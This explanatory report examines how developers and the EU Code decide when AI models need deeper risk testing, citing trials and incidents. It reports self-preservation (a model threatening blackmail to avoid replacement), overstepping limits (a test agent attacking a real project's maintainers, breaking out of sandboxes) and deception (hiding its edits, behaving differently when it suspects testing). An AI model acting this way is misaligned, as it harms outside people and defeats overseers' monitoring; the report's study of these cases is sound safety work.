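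5. **September.** The second assessment finds the risk acceptable. The developer sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model.
6. **November.** The developer wants to let the model work ten times longer on each task. This could materially increase its abilities, so the developer must update the assessment first.

The Code did not require the developer to set its escalation threshold at 50% in May. If the developer had chosen 70%, the HonestCyberEval score would not have led to deeper testing, and until the assessment before release, staff might have kept using a model that increasingly ignored limits.

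### How much the Code leaves to developers

Critics object to this freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks. Developers use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office has trouble comparing their results. It also has little information about how they escalate worrying findings. GovAI recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a named response. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on implementing its requirements.

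*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) groups 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and combines their results into ratings. Changing the rule for combining the results can change the models' ratings and their order. Two developers who follow the Code and get identical benchmark results could therefore disagree about whether to escalate.

Companies that have signed the Code must give the AI Office their full framework, including the reasons for their trigger points, and keep track of key decisions in case it asks for them. The public may see only a summary. For these companies, Martino Lena (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions.

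The AI Office also has limited means to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify test results and compute use.

The drafters left out detailed rules for two reasons. Samwald and colleagues call the best way to assess these models "an evolving challenge" and want developers to be free to find better methods. They also want scrutiny to match the risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already dropped numerical performance indicators in favour of stronger reporting duties.

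Mougan, who works at the AI Office, and colleagues add that EU law requires regulators' demands to be proportionate, so a regulator should not insist on an expensive test when a cheaper one would be equally informative. They acknowledge that no established method exists for weighing a test's value against its burden, and that the final choice involves judgement.

The speed of progress supports the drafters' decision not to put a score in the Code itself. A CyBench cut-off chosen in July 2025 would have been out of date within a year. Vanschoren suggests that expert groups could keep benchmarks and thresholds current by updating them about every six months.

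A developer can revise its own framework much faster than the EU can revise the Code. The Code could therefore require each framework to state the benchmark, the test conditions and the score that would trigger a deeper assessment. Developers would still choose the score, but the AI Office could check whether they had kept to it.

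## Triggers in AI companies' safety policies

The EU Code lets each developer choose the score that triggers deeper testing, so readers have to look for that score in the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies on how they test for catastrophic risks, but none of the versions described here gives a benchmark score at which deeper testing must begin.

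California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. Both laws let the developer choose the tests and scores. Companies mostly address such laws in documents separate from their older safety policies. Anthropic (2026) has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover the California and EU rules. The older policies contain the triggers and go beyond what the law requires.

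### Anthropic's two-stage assessment

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic used a procedure much like the one the Berkeley researchers had proposed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to include it, staff began with a preliminary assessment, using automated tests to compare a model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A new comprehensive assessment was due in either of two cases:

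- The model represented at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months of improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A model trained with twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient would therefore meet the first condition. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition was met.

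In the comprehensive assessment, staff had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from each capability threshold. If they could not, the company had to strengthen its safeguards.

A model's propensities did not trigger either stage. They mattered only once the model could automate a large amount of AI research. Anthropic would then have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

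The company also turned one capability threshold into something closer to an escalation threshold. Under the 2023 policy, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. From 2024, reaching that level was only a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds

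In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The new version still describes dangerous levels of capability, but Anthropic no longer promises to have a fixed set of safeguards in place at each level regardless of what its competitors do.

One reason was that test results had become hard to interpret. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Earlier that month, Anthropic had reported a similar problem with its threshold for AI research, which took more subjective judgement to rule out than the company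 wanted.

Another reason was that Anthropic might be unable to build the required safeguards alone. For example, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

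Fixed thresholds can also distort the measurement. If declaring a threshold crossed would force a company to stop work until it had safeguards it could not build, its staff would have a strong reason to conclude from ambiguous results that the model was below it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who developed the original idea with METR in 2023, explains that such policies were meant to make developers work urgently on safeguards. The same pressure can lead developers to argue about the test instead.

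Version 3 weakens that incentive by reducing the consequences of admitting that a model is dangerous. It also gives the company less reason to have safeguards ready on time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

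Anthropic's reasons for dropping fixed rules apply much more strongly to safeguards than to further testing. An ambiguous result is a poor basis for halting a company's work, but it should lead to red-team testing, which any company can do without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have dropped the fixed safeguards and kept a numerical rule for starting a comprehensive assessment.

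Such a rule would be useful mainly for smaller models and updates, since flagships need a full assessment whatever they score.

### What starts an assessment at Anthropic now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Most assessments under it happen on a regular schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or by automating research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

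Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company then has 30 days to publish.

The policy does not define "significantly" numerically. It also does not specify what result would move a model from quick tests to deeper ones, so staff decide how far to take each evaluation.

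Propensity counts for more than it did in version 2.2. A separate analysis can cover how a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, change earlier conclusions. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment also depends on how people use the model. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. A model could therefore reach the threshold because staff gave it more access, even if its benchmark scores didn't change.

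Once a model is past that threshold, Anthropic wants developers to argue that it won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, the argument may rely mainly on what the model can't do. As models improve, the argument needs more evidence about their behaviour and about the monitoring and restrictions around them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report combined all three kinds of evidence. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment would probably cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It also argued that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment that did exist.

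The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether the company can go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. The trust can ask for an outside review at any time. It is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

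### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit two-step procedure of the three. OpenAI starts with scalable evaluations, automated tests that give a rough, indirect measure of a dangerous capability. Each has an indicative threshold, a preset score at which the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the evidence is still unclear, OpenAI can order a deep dive, which may include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

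OpenAI runs its scalable evaluations on every frontier model it plans to release. It also runs them on agents that substantially extend what its models can do, even if only staff will use them, and on smaller updates that are unexpectedly capable.

An indicative threshold is similar to an escalation threshold, but reaching it does not automatically trigger a deep dive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, first reviews the results. It can ask for a deep dive or decide that the existing evidence is enough to determine whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. The group then recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

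OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds in each field. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as this doesn't increase overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

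Propensity doesn't count towards these thresholds. OpenAI considers it when deciding whether its safeguards against a misbehaving model are good enough, and evidence that the model follows instructions can help show that they are.

The company gave behaviour a larger role after the Hugging Face break-in. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, it said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also described a monitoring system that works like an escalation rule for individual actions:

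1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning.
3. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

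This monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The monitoring can catch misconduct that a propensity benchmark missed, but only after the model has started to act. Developers could also use its alerts to trigger deeper testing, for instance by sending a model to the red team after a confirmed breach.

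OpenAI has said the 2025 framework is no longer enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would move the decision well before release, and runs would stop by default unless developers had evidence to justify continuing them.

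There is some dispute about who would do the deeper testing at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations

Google DeepMind separates the two kinds of threshold more clearly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company regularly runs early-warning evaluations on its most powerful models, and on any model that seems to have made an exceptional jump in capability. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

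The safety margin therefore has to cover the time between tests. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60, scores have been rising by 4 points a month, and the company tests every three months. It should set the alert threshold no higher than 48. If it tested every six months, the threshold could be no higher than 36. These figures are invented. The framework gives neither alert scores nor a fixed interval, though in the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

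When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, consult outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, a corporate governance body must judge the case for its safety adequate before general release.

For misalignment, the company assesses whether a model could undermine human control, not how often it tries. A model reaches the first critical level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine control. A capable model that has never misbehaved would still reach this level, which is sensible when a good propensity score may only mean that the model recognised the test. But an agent that often breaks rules clumsily would not reach it, however much access it had.

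### METR's layered template

METR's template for developers below the frontier is the clearest example of a layered policy. It has a general capability threshold, then pre-hazard thresholds, then hazardous-capability thresholds. A developer of a coding agent might fill it in like this, with invented scores:

| Layer | Result | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| General capability threshold | The agent solves 40% of a broad set of programming and reasoning tasks | Run specialised tests, such as hacking benchmarks |
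| Pre-hazard threshold | It solves 60% of the hacking tasks | Start a red-team evaluation |
| Hazardous-capability threshold | The red team gets it to break into a well-defended server without human help | Strengthen safeguards before release or wider internal use |

This way, each result has one consequence, which staff know before the test. The pre-hazard threshold is an escalation threshold, and the hazardous-capability threshold is what most companies call a capability threshold.

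The first layer saves money only for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, because a flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI would exceed any useful general threshold. Developers of specialised models, such as those trained mostly on biological data, should go straight to the specialised tests. Developers would also need to add a propensity test, because all three layers measure only capability. A bad result on that test could, for example, lower the pre-hazard threshold from 60% to 45%.

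### The company policies side by side

| Policy | What starts an evaluation | What leads to a deeper one | Whether propensity counts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025, replaced) | A new model, or improvements to an old one | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Not as a trigger | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | A report every 3–6 months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | No fixed result; staff judge | Yes, as evidence about risk | The same two, with board and trust approval in some cases |
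| OpenAI (April 2025, rewrite announced) | A frontier release, a major new agent or an unexpected jump | An indicative threshold, then the advisory group's judgement | In judging safeguards, not in capability thresholds | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Regular tests, or an exceptional jump in capability | An alert threshold | Mainly capability to undermine control | Corporate governance bodies |

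Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, by contrast, treats propensity as a source of risk in its own right. None of the policies in the table automatically requires red-teaming when a model gets a bad propensity score.

### How measurable the triggers are

A precise trigger lets a company tell when it has broken its own rule. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also found that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish a required sixfold buffer below the threshold, and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A similar lapse would be much harder to find today, because no number defines when a model is "significantly more capable."

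Anthropic replaced those rules because the three-month deadline had forced teams to test often instead of improving their methods, and because researchers could not justify a precise buffer. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, called the 2024 revision a step backwards because it replaced precisely defined thresholds with more qualitative ones. It lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

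The same trade-off appears in the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. In the company's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace. Even with these figures, someone has to estimate what progress would have been without AI's help.

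Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes. It acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to turn into a workable test.

OpenAI's capability thresholds have similar problems. A model reaches "High" in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets this threshold. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. An outsider who has only the framework can therefore know that indicative thresholds exist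 but not when a model has reached one.

In summer 2025, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that even the companies with the most thorough testing usually left out the reasoning connecting a test to the risk. Publishing a threshold score would not fix this by itself. If a company promised to start red-teaming at 60% on a hacking benchmark, it would also have to explain why a model that scored 55% was unlikely to be dangerous.

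Outside review can help only if the rule is specific enough to check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to examine whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That reviewer can check whether a Risk Report came out on time, but would have trouble proving that the company should have analysed a particular model sooner.

In 2024, Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a good reason to keep scores out of the main policy, but a company could still list them in a dated annex and record any change before testing the next model. It could show the annex to reviewers and regulators without publishing the most sensitive tests.

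## How well escalation has worked so far

The most direct test of an escalation rule would start with capability and propensity scores for a large group of models. Researchers would record which models the rule sent to the red team, then red-team all of them, including the ones it cleared, and count the missed hazards and false alarms. None of the trials, decisions and incidents below follows that design. Each tests only part of the rule:

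- Uplift trials compare a model's benchmark scores with the help it gives real people. They rarely cover low-scoring models, so they can reveal false alarms but hardly ever missed hazards.
- Precautionary decisions show that a worrying result led a developer to act, but not whether the action was necessary.
- Incidents prove that a hazard was real, and earlier test results then show whether anyone had been warned. They are no help in counting false alarms.
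- Outside reviews show whether specialists with access to private evidence agree with the developer.

### Biology benchmarks and uplift trials

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help beginners in biology. One used computer tasks and the other took place in a real laboratory, and the results were very different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks, including the VCT, to compare novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, took on longer coding and agent tasks, usually one each. Participants with models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to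 6.9), in line with the figure Zhang gives. Novices with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

Benchmark scores would have predicted most of this, because the participants were answering benchmark questions. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so a model's own score often overestimated what a novice could achieve with it. The written and multiple-choice results also come from only ten people, so they are less certain than they might appear from the number of questions.

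*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together resemble viral reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet. They registered their analysis plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

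| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only nine people completed the workflow, four with models and five without, so the trial could have missed a large effect. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate would have required about 320 people in each group. Participants with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean models lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

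The VCT would have been a poor guide to these results. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the trial began, had scored about twice the expert average. If that meant a novice with o3 would work like an expert, the trial should have found a wide gap between the groups. But VCT questions clearly describe a problem that someone has already noticed, while a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, explain it to the model, recognise which parts of the answer matter and carry them out by hand. The paper similarly notes that benchmarks don't test whether novices can draw out a model's expert knowledge or apply it over a long project.

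The two trials support using a high capability score to trigger deeper testing, but not to replace it, because the same generation of models looked transformative in one trial and modestly useful at best in the other. Neither trial measured propensity. The laboratory results are out of date as a measure of current danger, because the best models now score considerably higher than o3 on the VCT.

The deeper cyber security tests discussed here had agents working alone, so they don't measure how much a model helps a beginner. This gap matters less once an agent can carry out an attack by itself. The tests do show how much a quick test can underestimate a model's ability. In the UK hacking test that OpenAI cites, the model was still improving when it reached the largest token budget.

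METR had a related problem in June 2026, when its quick tests of Claude Mythos 5 could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could do. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Cyber and software tests both count for the capability trigger because, in each case, quick testing left a question that only a longer evaluation could settle.

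### Precautions taken before the evidence was clear

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which it had done for every earlier model, but it had not established that the model needed these measures.

One of the tests behind that judgement was an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those using only the internet. People using Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day under its existing safeguards, scored 42%. The laboratory trial later that year suggests that a better plan may not make a novice much more successful in the laboratory. But that trial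 included only novices, and very few of them completed the workflow, so it doesn't show that the Opus 4 decision was a false alarm.

Capability tests led to the weapons safeguards, regardless of how Opus 4 behaved, but testers had also found behaviour that worried them. In one contrived scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version because it was so ready to deceive people. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. Opus 4 therefore supports using both triggers, because an outside evaluator's behavioural tests identified a problem that the capability tests were not designed to detect.

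OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. The company rated it "High" for biological risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the matching safeguards anyway. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. These decisions are evidence for the capability trigger only, because neither depended on how often the model misbehaved.

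A different decision that August shows how much can depend on the reference model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to see what an attacker could make it do before releasing it. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, and that OpenAI's researchers concluded its release could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI released the model because the fine-tuned version still did worse than the reference model, o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High level. If OpenAI had been wrong about o3, it would probably have been wrong about gpt-oss too, and it could not have withdrawn the weights.

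The gpt-oss case supports using capability benchmarks to trigger deeper testing in one respect, since the developer followed its benchmarks with adversarial fine-tuning that a real attacker might use. The original model's propensity was irrelevant because anyone could retrain it.

By 2026, developers faced the same uncertainty over more serious capabilities, for example with Opus 4.6 on state weapons programmes and OpenAI's Astra on cyberattacks. Astra is the better example for the capability trigger because further evidence supported OpenAI's original warning.

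The other precautions are much harder to judge, because nobody can see what would have happened without the safeguards. We would expect a year without a biological attack whether or not they were necessary. A developer could learn more by retesting such a model a year later, with better elicitation and a larger uplift trial, to find out whether it had the capability. The result would be of little use for that model by then, but it would help calibrate the threshold for the next one.

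### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a routine capability test when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute wanted to compare an old cyber range (a practice network for attacks) with a new one. It had no plan to measure propensity, and it had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent spent three days researching an open-source project's maintainers, submitting malicious code and using several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. Security staff found out only because the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides the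 origin of internet traffic, set off a general alarm. They stopped all the runs within about an hour.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 in those conditions would probably be between 10% and 36%. They weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

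The conditions were also unusual. Besides the open internet connection and disabled filters, a mistake in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules. Their situation resembled that of agents in PropensityBench, where the permitted tool never works. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the attacks, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

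Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the test, attributed this incident and the company's own earlier ones partly to two tendencies in its models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. There had been warnings of both, since Anthropic said it had described them in earlier system cards.

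Behavioural tests had found the relevant tendencies before July, but AISI did not restrict internet access in response. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier generations of models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid real people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

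The incident supports using both capability and propensity as triggers. The jump in capability should have prompted the institute to reconsider its test environment, and the earlier reports of bad behaviour gave it a reason to watch for attacks on outsiders. A rule based on capability alone would have sent Mythos 5 for deeper testing, but a team that looked only at hacking ability could have seen a successful attack as a good score.

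### Anthropic's search for similar incidents

An even earlier warning, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during an outside partner's tests. It found three of them in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a group of transcripts, and the company found the January incident among them while gathering records for METR. That incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

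Anthropic then ran its two-stage scan on about 481 million transcripts. That was a large improvement on the July search, but it doesn't rule out more incidents. A crude scan can miss unusual signs of internet access, and Claude may accept another Claude model's bad excuse for its actions.

The search screened transcripts of past runs, not models awaiting a decision, so it isn't evidence for either trigger. It does show that a developer can miss a hazard by leaving some records out of the search, even if no threshold is set too high. The same thing would happen if a developer benchmarked its main models but forgot an early version it was already using in tests.

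### What the October replays found

To learn why Mythos 5 had attacked, Järviniemi and colleagues returned it to just before it submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, agents work from a summary of their earlier work because the full record is too long. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the internet. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

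With about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. With all 16 facts, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, but with only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For instance, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. If Mythos 5 were merely careless, some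 of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

These findings affect how developers should measure propensity. Mythos 5 would have passed a questionnaire, because it usually gave the right answer once it had enough information. Only a test that let it act showed the problem. All of the other six models in this experiment except Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

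The researchers then ran a broader test with eight models and 100 simulated cyber challenges. In each challenge, the agent started from a record of failed attempts and could attack an outsider through the software supply chain by slipping malicious code into a program the target uses.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
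| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

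Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly decided that an attack would be wrong. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might have attacked if the job had been easier. The two models would have looked equally safe on a propensity score that counted only completed attacks. Some of the more capable models also attacked more often than their predecessors. Mythos 5 had a higher rate than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had higher rates than GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this might be partly because practical obstacles faded.

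This is the strongest evidence so far for using the two scores together. GPT-5.5 resembles the model in the earlier four-model example that behaves badly but is less capable. The developer of such a model should retest it whenever its abilities improve. Recording how far each run got and why it stopped would help identify these models before they can complete an attack.

The results also offer a rough check on Anthropic's behavioural audits. In September, Mythos 5 ranked behind Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on the company's overall misalignment score, as it did in the UK test. But three models from one company are far too few to validate a benchmark, and Anthropic published the comparison after the July incident, so it was not a prediction. Both tests also relied on an AI auditor in a simulated setting, so agreement with a team of human specialists would be more convincing.

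Two kinds of suspicion could have distorted the rates, in opposite directions. An agent that thinks the target is simulated may attack it more readily than it would a real one. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32% rate may be too high. An agent that thinks its behaviour is being tested may hold back. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not say how much of the fall from 60% to almost nothing came from better alignment.

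### Sandbox tests of later models

Anthropic's own tests show a similar fall. In a sandbox the company had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 in September and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference between the last two is too small to mean much, but the drop from 39% is unlikely to be chance.

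It is easier to explain as test recognition. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, the share the UK institute found in a different evaluation, and never broke out in those. All its breakouts would then have come from the remaining 4% of scenarios, and it would have broken out in 78% of those. The true rate for an unsuspecting model is probably much lower, but the overall breakout rate of 3.1% can't show that.

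Mythos 5's 39% result supports the propensity trigger, since any reasonable cut-off would have sent the model to the red team. Before using Mythos 5.2's 3.1% result to excuse it from deeper testing, the developer would have to show that the score stays that low when the model has little reason to suspect it is being tested.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar view of the company's broader case for safety. They agreed with Anthropic's August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But this was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the limits of what the models could do, giving much less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

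The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

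If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the argument weakens with every gain in capability. METR's June tests of Mythos 5 had also shown that it is hard to tell how much of the argument still holds. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limit of its assessment, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The October review therefore supports the capability trigger, and it is evidence against relying on good propensity results to clear a model, though not against using bad ones to start an investigation.

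A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), examined how Anthropic had applied its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The evaluators had much more access this time, including extensive unpublished data. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though Anthropic had not declared this at the time.

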